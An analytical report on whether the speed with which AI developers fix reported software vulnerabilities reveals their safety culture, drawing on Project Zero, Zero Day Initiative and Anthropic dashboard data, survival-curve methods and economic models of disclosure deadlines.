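# Vulnerability response speed as an indicator of AI developers' safety practice

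## What could the speed of a fix tell us about an AI developer?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a service that lets someone do what its security rules forbid, such as reading another customer's files. Companies that develop AI models ship a lot of ordinary software around those models, including chat apps, coding tools, programming interfaces, and the servers behind them. That software has vulnerabilities like any other. Outsiders find some of them and report them to the company, which later ships a fix and often publishes a notice. Anyone who knows the dates can calculate how long each step took.

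People outside an AI developer can sometimes work out how long it took to fix a vulnerability. They also want to know how seriously the developer takes the risks of its models, but most of the relevant work happens out of their sight. The question is whether the speed of a fix is any guide to how seriously the developer takes those risks.

AI models can also go wrong without faulty code. A model behaviour flaw is a repeatable way that a model breaks its developer's stated rules. For example, a chatbot might give out forbidden instructions whenever a user asks for them in verse. The clock described below times responses to vulnerabilities, not to behaviour flaws.

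### The life of one flaw

Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant that customers install on their laptops. The assistant is supposed to ask permission before it runs any command. On 3 February the developer ships rewritten code for reading file names. From then on, a file with a specially crafted name can make the assistant run a command without asking.

An outside researcher is the first to notice the flaw, on 14 May. The researcher spends a few days on a demonstration and reports the flaw on 18 May. A security engineer at the company acknowledges the report on 20 May. By 29 May the security team has finished triage, which means it has reproduced the flaw, judged how bad it is and set its priority. Programmers complete the corrected code on 19 June. The company releases it in a new version on 26 June, and a typical customer installs that version on 10 July. On 17 July the company publishes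 a security advisory, a public notice that discloses the vulnerability, lists the affected versions and explains how to stay safe.

| From | To | Interval | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Discovery | Undetected period | 100 |
| Discovery | Report | Reporting delay | 4 |
| Report | Acknowledgement | Acknowledgement time | 2 |
| Acknowledgement | End of triage | Triage time | 9 |
| End of triage | Code fix | Development time | 21 |
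| Code fix | Release | Release delay | 7 |
| Release | Installation | Patch gap | 14 |
| Installation | Advisory | Advisory lag | 7 |

Real cases are less orderly than the invented one. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated disclosures since 1988, puts public awareness before deployment in its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, whereas the invented customer had the fix a week before the advisory came out. CERT/CC also notes that phases can change order or repeat, for instance when each recipient of a report has to validate it again.

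The invented company's "patch latency" depends on which dates are used. Its programmers could fairly say 32 days, from report to code fix. A product manager would say 39, from report to release. A customer's IT department, concerned with its own diligence, would count the 14 days from release to installation. Someone worried about exposure would count from the day the flaw first shipped, which gives 143 days to the release or 157 to installation. A journalist with only the researcher's blog post and the advisory would arrive at 60. All of these figures are correct, but a comparison that mixes them is worthless. Time to fix here always means the days from the report to a fix that users have or can install, so this company's figure is 39. Any figure based on other dates should state which dates it uses.

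The count also depends on the kind of product. If the same flaw had been on the developer's own servers, the code fix, release and installation could have been a single event, with no customer needing to do anything. If it had been in a third-party software library, there would have been an extra wait between the library's maintainers having a fix and the developer putting it into its own product. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, calls this wait the "upstream patch gap". If the assistant's source code had been public, the week between code fix and release would have been dangerous in itself, because attackers study patches to learn what they repair. For that reason, Google Project Zero (2019) treats a public source patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure.

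### How disclosure works

Most of these dates exist because of a custom called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor (whoever makes the product) privately and publishes later, usually after a fix or a deadline, because publicity before a fix can help attackers while users have no remedy. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* also covers the wider process, including sharing information among everyone the flaw affects.

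A vendor could delay a fix indefinitely, so some finders set a disclosure deadline, a date on which they will publish the vulnerability whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero's deadline is 90 days.

Once a flaw is public, it may get a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue that gives known vulnerabilities identifiers. The catalogue is voluntary. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), numbering authorities assign the identifiers, and many of these authorities are suppliers writing entries about their own products. The catalogue gained 48,171 entries in 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) includes one forecast of 70,135 for 2026. Many fixes never appear in the catalogue. A silent fix is one that a vendor ships without an advisory or release note saying that it closes a vulnerability.

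Severity scores rank flaws by how much harm they could do. The most common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10, and many organisations use the grades low, medium, high and critical. Assessors can grade the same flaw differently. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a guide to the company's public record of flaws found by its Claude models, lists separate grades from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer of the affected software. Anyone comparing how fast two vendors fix their "critical" flaws needs to know who graded them.

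A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. OpenAI runs one for security and another for safety, which covers problems that pose a real risk of abuse but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. People already treat bounty programmes as a sign of quality. HackerOne, which sells bounty services, writes in *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that a bounty programme "has been noted as an indicator of maturity".

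### Vendor and finder

AI developers appear in vulnerability records in two easily confused roles. When an outsider reports a flaw in ChatGPT or in Claude's coding tool, the developer is the vendor, and the response time shows how quickly its own staff act. The developer is the finder when its model discovers a flaw in someone else's software, so the response time then depends on whoever maintains that software.

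The finder's role has grown very quickly. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 3.5 times as many new high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 as in any month before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, whose maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. The resulting patch rate of 12% measures how those maintainers are coping with a large volume of reports, not how quickly Anthropic fixes its own flaws.

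Company policies also differ depending on whether the company is reporting a flaw or receiving a report. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets targets of 30 days for publishing critical and high-severity flaws that Claude finds and 45 days for the rest, or sooner if a patch comes out. Until then the deadline is 90 days. These targets put pressure on other vendors, while a separate policy governs reports that outsiders make to Anthropic. As a finder, OpenAI declines to commit to strict publication timelines (*Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, 2025). As a vendor, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge incoming reports within three business days, a target that covers only the shortest interval in the table above and not the time to fix.

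The CVE catalogue's administrators also separate the role of vendor from that of finder. Callahan reported on the site Forkast that Anthropic became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026 for the software it develops, maintains or distributes, which is a vendor's authority. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* offers AI companies a finder's authority, under which they must not assign a CVE number to a flaw in a product whose supplier is already a numbering authority.

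Sometimes the same company finds and fixes a flaw. Google's Project Zero looks for flaws in Chrome and Android as well as in other firms' products, and it reports the ones in Google's products through the same procedure an outside researcher would use. The time to fix those flaws measures how fast the Chrome or Android team responds. How a developer behaves as a finder may well matter too, including whether it gives volunteers enough time and checks its reports before sending them, but that is separate from how fast it repairs its own products.

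### What outsiders would like to see

Older industries use the term "safety culture" for the larger thing that outsiders want to know about. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident (IAEA, 1998). IAEA's *Safety Culture* defines it as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, says in *What is safety culture?* that no universal definition exists and lists several, beginning with "the way we do things around here". This report uses "safety culture" to mean the shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when no one is checking.

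Safety culture is hard to measure because it concerns what people do when no one is checking, and an inspector sees the organisation only while checking it. Staff surveys have limits too, because culture often affects behaviour unconsciously, as Caroline Pike, an adviser at the IAEA, said in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. The nuclear industry looked for outward signs early on. The report that set out the concept, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), has a chapter headed "Tangible evidence".

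The public has mostly testimony by which to judge AI developers' safety culture. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of very capable AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark that The Next Web quoted in a report on later departures. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in autumn 2026 and called the culture there "broken" in an interview (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Readers outside the company have little means of deciding between these accounts. Regulators have a similar difficulty. Under the EU's code of practice, providers of AI models should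 foster a healthy risk culture, for example by reminding staff of the whistleblower policy and allowing internal challenges to decisions, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. It is harder for a company to document whether staff dare to challenge decisions than to document that it reminded them of the policy.

The date of a fix is an appealing stand-in for safety practices that are harder to observe, because it shows when the developer acted and people outside the company can report it.

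### The inference, and where it could break

To get from fix dates to safety culture, one has to accept three claims.

1. Public dates measure how fast a developer responds to reports of vulnerabilities.
2. That speed reflects how the developer runs its security work.
3. The way it runs its security work reflects how it treats other risks, including severe ones from its models.

The claim about dates fails if the dates are missing or mean something other than what the reader assumes. An advisory carries its own date but need not carry the date of the report. Project Zero is unusual in publishing the report date before the deadline for a fix has passed. Its table *Reporting Transparency* (Google Project Zero, 2025) lists a report about macOS that Apple received on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Flaws in hosted services are harder to follow. OpenAI generally reserves no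 CVE for problems on its servers, so it could receive a report of such a flaw and fix it without leaving an entry in the CVE catalogue. Developers can also change which date they publish. Until August 2026, the cards on Anthropic's dashboard gave a date headed "Reported to tracker"; they now give one headed "Discovered or logged", which can be earlier. An analyst who measured from the new date would find longer delays in the same cases.

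Averaging only the flaws a vendor has fixed can make it look faster than it is, because the average leaves out flaws that are still open. Statisticians call these open flaws censored observations, because only a lower limit on their time to fix is known. Suppose a vendor has five reported flaws and fixed three of them after 10, 20 and 30 days, while the other two are still open after 200. Its average time to fix is 20 days if only the fixed flaws are counted.

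Even if the dates are reliable, speed might reflect something other than how well the security team works. Some flaws are hard to repair, and a company whose products all run on its own servers can deploy a fix without waiting for customers. Who reports the flaw may also matter, since Project Zero understands that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that came without a deadline. Rushing can also produce a bad patch. Project Zero's researchers have several times seen a first patch that was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability, and a measure based only on speed would have counted those patches as successes.

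The case for using response speed as an indicator depends mostly on the last claim, and there is a reasonable argument for it. To fix a reported flaw quickly, people in a company have to accept bad news from a stranger, take engineers off new features and admit the mistake in public. The same habits would be useful when a test shows that a new model is dangerous, and the same executives set the budgets for security and model safety. If leadership affects both, a company's security work could be evidence of how it handles its other safety work.

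But fixing security flaws and managing model risks may have little to do with each other. Security teams are often separate from the teams that study model risks. They work to outside deadlines, and their customers will complain or leave after a breach, while a finding about a model's behaviour may have no outside reporter and no deadline. The stakes also differ, since a patch takes some engineers a few weeks, while a company that holds back a model can lose its place in the market. Robinson complained that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, and that could be true even of a company that answers every vulnerability report within a week.

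Even if all three claims are roughly true, the speed of a fix can be a weak guide to how a developer treats other risks. Suppose each claim links two quantities with a correlation of 0.7, which would be strong for research on organisations, and each quantity is related to later ones only through the next. The correlation between the first and last quantities is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Squaring that shows that fix dates would account for about 12% of the variation in how developers treat other risks. The 0.7 is made up, and a common cause such as leadership could make the first and last quantities more closely correlated than this calculation suggests.

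### Three tests for the measure

A measure is valid to the extent that it tracks what it is meant to measure. Testing the validity of fix times means comparing them with independent evidence of the same thing, such as staff surveys, inspections or accident records. Fix times might be a valid measure of how a developer handles security reports but a poor measure of its safety culture, so each claim needs its own evidence.

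A measure of response speed needs to be hard to game once developers know they are being measured. If a company can lower its figure without handling risk any better, for instance by measuring from the end of triage instead of from the report, a measure that used to work may stop working when customers or regulators begin to rely on it.

The time a developer takes to fix a vulnerability adds information about its safety culture only if it would change the estimate of someone who already knew everything else in public view. That includes the developer's size, its published safety policies, its past incidents, and what former staff have said. Suppose that large, rich developers patch faster and also treat risk more carefully, but that among developers of the same size the two are unrelated. Fix times would then correlate with safety culture across the industry, but an observer who already knew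 each developer's size would learn nothing new about its safety culture from its fix time.

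## How long do software vendors take to fix flaws, and what sets the pace?

To judge whether an AI developer fixes flaws quickly, an outsider needs to know how long software vendors usually take. Project Zero reports flaws to many vendors under the same 90-day deadline and keeps an unusually detailed public record of the dates. Schoen, a member of the team, analysed that record in *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (2022). Of the 376 flaws the team reported under the standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, vendors had fixed 351, declined to fix 14 and left 11 open by the time Schoen wrote. The 346 fixed flaws that Schoen tabulated by vendor took an average of 61 days to fix.

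| Vendor | Fixed flaws | Fixed by day 90 | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 44 |
| Mozilla | 10 | 9 | 46 |
| Adobe | 19 | 15 | 65 |
| Apple | 84 | 73 | 69 |
| Samsung | 10 | 8 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 83 |
| Oracle | 7 | 3 | 109 |
| Others | 55 | 48 | 44 |

This ranking is shaky. Oracle's last place, for example, rests on seven flaws. Schoen warns that the samples are small, so the differences between vendors may not be statistically significant. Schoen also warns that individual researchers chose what to examine, so a change of targets could move the averages as much as a change in any vendor's behaviour.

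A company's average fix time can also hide large differences between its products. Google's average of 44 days covers the Chrome browser, at about 30 days, and Pixel phones, at 72 days on six flaws. Fixes took 70 days for Apple's iPhone software and 72 for Samsung's phones, so the three rival phone makers were closer to each other than Google's phone team was to its browser team. The gap remained in 2026. On 3 November, Google Project Zero listed six reports from that year that had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of them were about Android or Pixel. Fixes for the year's three reports about V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, had taken 12, 21 and 58 days. Judging a company's attitude to safety by its fix times therefore requires explaining why that attitude would vary so much between two of its products.

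The average time to fix a flaw, across all vendors, fell from 67 days for flaws Project Zero reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Applying the 2021 averages to the 2019 mix of vendors gives 53 days, so the drop doesn't appear to come from Project Zero sending fewer reports to slow vendors. But this calculation treats the group that Schoen's yearly figures call "Others" as a single vendor. That group's average fell from 63 days to 29, which accounts for about nine of the roughly fourteen days gained. The group contains more than forty vendors that together received 14 of the 2021 reports, so most had none that year, and its average may have fallen because different vendors received reports. Apple, Microsoft and Linux did get faster, while Google was a little slower in 2021 than in 2019.

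### Newer figures

Fix times did not keep falling. In Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* (2025), which covers reports from June to December of that year, 37 flaws took an average of 81 days to fix. Three of them, all in a component called BigWave, took about 200 days each, and without them the average would be 70.

The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them on to vendors, provides a longer series of data. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median showed hardly any trend and was well above Project Zero's. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days and Project Zero gives them 90, so vendors may be working to the finder's deadline.

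Even for one vendor, the baseline fix time varies with who reported the flaws. Chrome took about 30 days on average to fix flaws reported by Project Zero, but Lbath and colleagues found a median of 50 days for all external reports from 2020 to 2023. Schoen had expected a difference of this kind, since vendors know that Project Zero's reports are reliable and that it will publish them.

Research on open-source packages gives some much shorter figures. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) lists several earlier results. One study of 269 packages from npm, the main library of JavaScript code, found that fixes took 11 days on average. Another, covering 3,094 vulnerabilities, found 26.4% of the security issues still unpatched 30 days after disclosure, counting from disclosure rather than from the private report. There is no single industry norm to hold an AI developer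 to, but sixty to a hundred days is ordinary for the large vendors' installed products, and a month is good.

### Waiting for the next release

Most vendors reveal only when they received a report and when they shipped the fix. For open-source browsers, the public can also see when the flaw was corrected in the code, because developers publish that code before they release the new version. For 75 browser flaws, Schoen separately measured the time from the report to the published code and from the published code to the release.

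| Browser | Flaws | Days from report to public patch | Days from public patch to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

WebKit was 42.8 days slower than Chrome. Only 6.3 of those days passed before the code was fixed. The other 36.5, or 85% of the gap, passed while a finished patch waited to reach users. Apple's programmers were a week behind Google's, and Apple's release process was five weeks behind. (Firefox's split is harder to read, since Mozilla deliberately holds back security patches to shorten the time in which attackers can study them.)

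Finished fixes often wait because vendors release updates on a schedule. If a product ships every 28 days and a fix is equally likely to be ready on any of them, the average wait is 14 days, however quickly the programmers work. A fix that misses the cut-off by a day waits almost four weeks. Apple ships WebKit fixes as part of operating system updates, which are larger and need more testing. Microsoft releases most of its security updates once a month, and Schoen suspects that this explains both its high average and its frequent requests for the 14-day grace period. Chrome was then moving from a six-week cycle to a four-week one, and it also issues extra security releases.

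The time a vendor takes to fix a single flaw can depend heavily on chance. In autumn 2025, Project Zero reported four flaws in the same Adobe image software, on 17 September, 16 October, 3 November and 5 November. Adobe fixed all four on 17 November, so the fixes took 61, 32, 14 and 12 days. These times differ only because Project Zero reported the flaws on different dates.

The time a fix spends waiting for a scheduled release partly reflects a company's choices, since the company sets the schedule. Apple, for example, could have shipped WebKit fixes separately. But a company sets its schedule once, with testing costs and customers' patience in mind, and that schedule then determines most of the response time for every later flaw. An outsider who sees only the total time learns more about the schedule than about how staff reacted to a particular report.

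### One copy or a million

Fixes to hosted software, such as a chatbot on a website, mostly don't have to wait for a scheduled release, because the vendor runs the only copies that matter. An engineer corrects the code, runs the tests and replaces the program on the company's servers a few machines at a time. If errors increase, the engineer restores the old version. Users get the fix the next time they load the page. For a simple flaw, the whole process can take an afternoon. If the repair is difficult, the company can switch off the faulty feature in the meantime.

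Installed software has to work on machines that the vendor doesn't control. The vendor builds the fix for each version it still supports, tests it on different hardware and operating systems, and often sends it through an app store or a phone maker. A bad update on millions of laptops is very hard to reverse, so long testing can be the responsible choice. Once released, the fix still has to be installed. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that automatic updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates, and that in large companies a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

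Time to fix, as defined here, ends when users have the fix or can install it. All users of a hosted service are protected on that day, but with installed software, only the customers who update most promptly may be. Vendors had fixed 57 of the flaws in Project Zero's 2026 reports, but the date on which a first user's device was protected was known for only 11 of them.

AI developers offer both websites and software that runs on customers' computers. If one developer receives most of its reports about its website and another about a coding tool on customers' laptops, the first should look several weeks faster even if both are equally diligent. A fair comparison would look at the same kind of product from each developer.

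### Does severity matter?

The evidence is mixed on whether vendors fix the most dangerous flaws first. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that vendors were faster to fix flaws that expose or corrupt data than flaws that mainly take a system offline. It also found differences between open-source and proprietary vendors, and faster patching where there was pressure from legislation. But *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found no consistent difference in patch times between critical flaws and the rest, and suggested that many organisations run similar release cycles whatever the severity. Its median of 1,335 days is so far from every other figure here that it presumably measures patch time differently, so its comparison between severity grades is more useful than the median itself.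 As its title indicates, *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) found that severity doesn't matter to patch times for the Linux kernel either.

If severity often makes little difference to when vendors release a fix, then a developer that reliably fixes critical flaws sooner than minor ones is doing something many vendors don't. The gap between its fix times for critical and minor flaws may be more informative than its overall average, because the same product and release schedule affect both kinds of fix.

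### Counting the flaws that are still open

All the averages so far exclude unfixed flaws. This barely affects Schoen's figures, where only 11 of 376 flaws were still open, but it seriously distorts recent data.

On 3 November, Project Zero's list for 2026 held 107 reports, of which vendors had fixed 57, in 48 days on average. The previous year's average was 81 days, but the drop is weak evidence that vendors got faster, because the 2026 average includes the quick fixes and not yet the slow ones. The other 50 reports, the censored observations, were still open, some of them only four days old. Counting them as fixed on 3 November would also be wrong, because it would give a four-day-old report a time to fix of four days.

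A survival curve uses the open cases without inventing an end for them. The standard version is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Here "survival" means that a flaw is still unfixed. For each age at which at least one fix arrived, count the reports still open and under observation just before it (n) and the fixes at that age (d). The share that stayed open is 1 − d/n. The estimated share still open at age t, written S(t), is the product of all these shares up to t:

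S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ)

An open report counts towards n until it reaches its present age, then drops out without counting as a fix. In the 2026 list, for example, 65 reports were still under observation at 36 days, and vendors fixed six at exactly that age. The factor is therefore 59/65, or about 0.91, which lowers the curve from 0.78 to 0.71. The four-day-old reports don't affect this factor because they have already dropped out of n.

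The curve reaches one half at 71 days, while the median among the fixed flaws alone is 42 days. The equivalent curve for the 2025 reports reaches one half at about 75 days, so the apparent drop from 81 days to 48 shrinks to a four-day difference between medians, which is negligible in samples of this size.

The method assumes that vendors will treat the newest reports much as they treated the older ones, which may not hold. It also treats every report as independent evidence, but Apple fixed eight of these flaws on a single day, so the 107 reports contain much less information than 107 independent ones would. I trust the direction of the correction more than the exact figure of 71.

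An average fix time that counts only fixed flaws can leave out the worst cases. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) gives a rough comparison from a small sample of flaws in programs that connect AI models to outside tools. On average, the fixed flaws had taken 37.3 days from public report to corrected code, while the unfixed ones had already been open for 92.3 days.

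### Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic's public count of the flaws its models found in open-source software is the most prominent recent example of these problems. It measures the maintainers' response to Anthropic's reports. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches (6%). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (12%).

The share of reports fixed so far depends partly on how long ago they were sent, so these figures don't establish that maintainers ignore nearly nine reports in ten, or that they became twice as responsive over the summer. If maintainers fix every flaw exactly 60 days after the report, and a finder sends ten reports a day, then after 90 days the maintainers have fixed 300 of 900 reports, or 33%. After 180 days they have fixed 1,200 of 1,800, or 67%. The share has doubled with no change in the maintainers' speed, and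 it stays below 100% as long as new reports keep arriving, even though every flaw gets fixed.

The total also includes reports that may not describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside firm's check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and it warns that these may contain false positives. Lbath and colleagues calculated that maintainers had fixed 25% of the firm-reviewed reports and 5% of those sent directly. Some of that gap may be due to differences in the reports' age or severity, but a combined fix rate doesn't accurately represent either group. The total also fell from October to November, when Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

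The patch count also has errors. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to find the patch itself. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but only 202 in the detailed ledger behind it. The ledger's dates are also open to dispute.

Early critics emphasized how few of the flaws had been patched. *Anthropic's Mythos reveals a growing security gap* (Goldman, 2026) repeated the company's statement in April that over 99% of the flaws its model had found were unpatched, but maintainers had not yet been told about many of them. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to see why. The complaint about withheld details has held up better than the one about patching,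 because most of the reports were then too recent to judge.

Anthropic's own summary had the opposite fault. *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them. The other 455 were still open, and Anthropic noted that it was early in the 90-day window. Because the average covers only the fastest seventh of the cases, it is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

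### What the surge of 2026 does to the numbers

Vulnerability reports have increased well beyond one company's programme. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE entries from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the entries in each quarter list an AI system as the finder, but most entries list no tool, so the share of flaws found by AI is unknown.

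When reports arrive faster than a team can fix the flaws, the wait for a fix keeps growing. If a team can fix 20 flaws a month and starts to receive 40, its backlog grows by 20 every month. If it works through reports in order, each month of the surge adds a month to the wait for the next report. Some maintainers seem to be in roughly this position. Several told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

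The reports have changed in quality as well as number. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, studied 120,918 bug reports, most of them not about security, from 101 open-source projects. The share with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. For a while, many AI-assisted reports were worthless. The file-transfer project curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after the share of reports it could confirm as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. That share had recovered to around 16% by April, and by October curl's maintainer described the problem as high volume and high quality. Good reports take maintainers more work than bad ones because they need a patch. Liu and colleagues also found that maintainers took fewer actions on bugs discovered by an AI than on comparable reports.

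Yet published fix times have barely changed. The Zero Day Initiative's median stayed in its usual range for 2026 as a whole. Chrome's median was 36 to 45 days for external reports, slightly shorter than before, and 16 to 26 days for reports that list an AI system as the finder. Vendors that search their own code seem to cope best. Lbath and colleagues describe three that shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate.

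The Zero Day Initiative's figures are less reassuring than they look, because they group flaws by release date and leave out those still open. A flaw reported in August that takes 150 days to fix cannot appear in them before January. When reports are increasing, a disproportionate share of each month's fixes comes from recent reports, which pulls the median down. The latest quarter's median of 148 days is the highest in the series, but it covers only six weeks and 28 flaws, so it could be the first sign of a backlog or just a bad month.

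Comparisons with earlier years have also become harder because more of the reported flaws are severe. The share of entries rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Among flaws of known age, severe ones at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often. A vendor that took 60 days to fix flaws in both 2024 and 2026 may have handled several times as much work in the second year, possibly with AI tools writing some of the patches. It is more useful to compare an AI developer with vendors of similar products that received similar reports in the same months, and to include cases that are still open.

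## Do disclosure deadlines make vendors faster?

The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors a longer deadline than Project Zero does, and it waits longer for fixes. Vendors may work to whatever deadline they face, or the two groups may report different kinds of flaws. Which explanation is right matters for judging AI developers, because a company that fixes flaws quickly only when someone threatens to publish them may treat less visible risks differently from one that fixes them quickly without that pressure.

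### The vendor's calculation

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) models a vendor as choosing the fix time that minimizes the sum of two costs. A faster fix costs more to develop because it takes engineers off other work. A slower fix leaves customers exposed for longer, and the vendor bears part of their losses. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) uses a similar formula and notes that the vendor's share of the losses depends on how willing customers are to punish it and how competitive the market is.

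An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that developing a fix in t days costs k/t thousand dollars, and that each day of delay costs the vendor m thousand dollars in borne losses:

total cost = k/t + m × t

Waiting one more day saves about k/t² in development and adds m in losses. The total is lowest when these amounts are equal, at t = √(k/m).

Suppose two vendors bear the same loss per day, m = 1. The first has a flaw that is easy to repair, with k = 900, and its best time is 30 days, while the second has a harder one, with k = 3,600, and its best time is 60 days. A third vendor with the harder flaw and m = 4 would also finish in 30 days, although it bears four times as much loss per day as the first. Speed therefore depends on both the vendor's concern and the cost of the repair, and an outsider who sees only the number of days can't separate them. Even m doesn't measure concern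 alone, since it combines care for customers with fear of losing them.

Publishing a flaw raises m, because attackers learn about it and customers know whom to blame. Suppose it raises m from 1 to 4. The table gives the vendor's best fix time, in days, for three flaws under different disclosure rules.

| Repair cost k | Secret until fixed | 90-day deadline | 30-day deadline | Published at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
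| 900 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 3,600 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

The 90-day deadline changes only the hardest case, which the vendor now finishes on day 90. With these numbers, every vendor that would otherwise have taken between 90 and 180 days would also finish on day 90. A fix that arrives just before a deadline is therefore weak evidence of how long the vendor would have taken without one.

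Shorter deadlines can also make a flaw public before it is fixed. Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 brings the hardest fix forward by a month, to day 60, but leaves the flaw public and unfixed from day 30 until then. Whether customers gain depends on how likely attackers were to find the flaw on their own before it was fixed.

### Evidence from the early 2000s

Arora and colleagues tested whether public disclosure makes vendors patch faster, using 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003. Because one vulnerability can affect several vendors' products, their data contain 1,429 vulnerability-vendor pairs. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch about two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. They also estimated that instant disclosure brings the patch about 35 days earlier.

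A vendor with a constant 1% chance of releasing a patch each day would take 100 days on average, and one with a 2.5% chance would take 40. In practice the daily chance varies, so the 35-day estimate is a better guide to the size of the effect than this calculation.

These data are observational, so they can't fully establish what publication causes. Finders may publish early because a vendor has ignored them, which would make disclosure look less effective than it is. A vendor and a coordinator may also agree on a date, and patches will then cluster around publication even if the pressure took effect weeks earlier. The average flaw in the sample affected more than three vendors. When one vendor's patch makes such a flaw public, the others get a hint about how to repair it as well as a reason to hurry. In the example's terms, publication can lower k as well as raise m.

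Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analyses data from the same research group, using US National Vulnerability Database records for 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones, the reverse of what Arora and colleagues found. The blogger suggests that finders tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and that vendors give those flaws priority. The blogger allowed for this with a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the momentary chance of a patch, and concluded that publication does speed vendors up, with patches for privately reported flaws taking 35% longer, or 63% longer in a later version.

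That conclusion appears to rest on a backwards reading of the model. In a Cox model of patch times, a positive coefficient means a higher chance of a patch at any given moment, and so a shorter wait. The post codes private disclosure as 1 and gets a positive average effect, which should mean that vendors patched private flaws sooner. The effect also varies widely by year. At average severity, the printed coefficients imply that an unpatched private flaw's chance of being patched at any given moment was 2.8 times a public flaw's in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Public disclosure would then have been associated with slower patching in the first two years and faster patching in the third. Shape of Code calls the model's quality "very poor", and results this unstable neither confirm nor overturn the earlier finding.

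Share prices provide separate evidence that publishing vulnerabilities costs vendors money. Telang and Wattal collected 146 announcements of vulnerabilities in the products of 18 listed companies and compared each share price's movement with its normal movement. Vendors lost about 0.6% of their market value on the day of the announcement, or $0.86 billion on average. They lost a further 0.8% when no patch was available. Missing a disclosure deadline can expose a vendor to this additional loss, because the vulnerability is then published without a patch.

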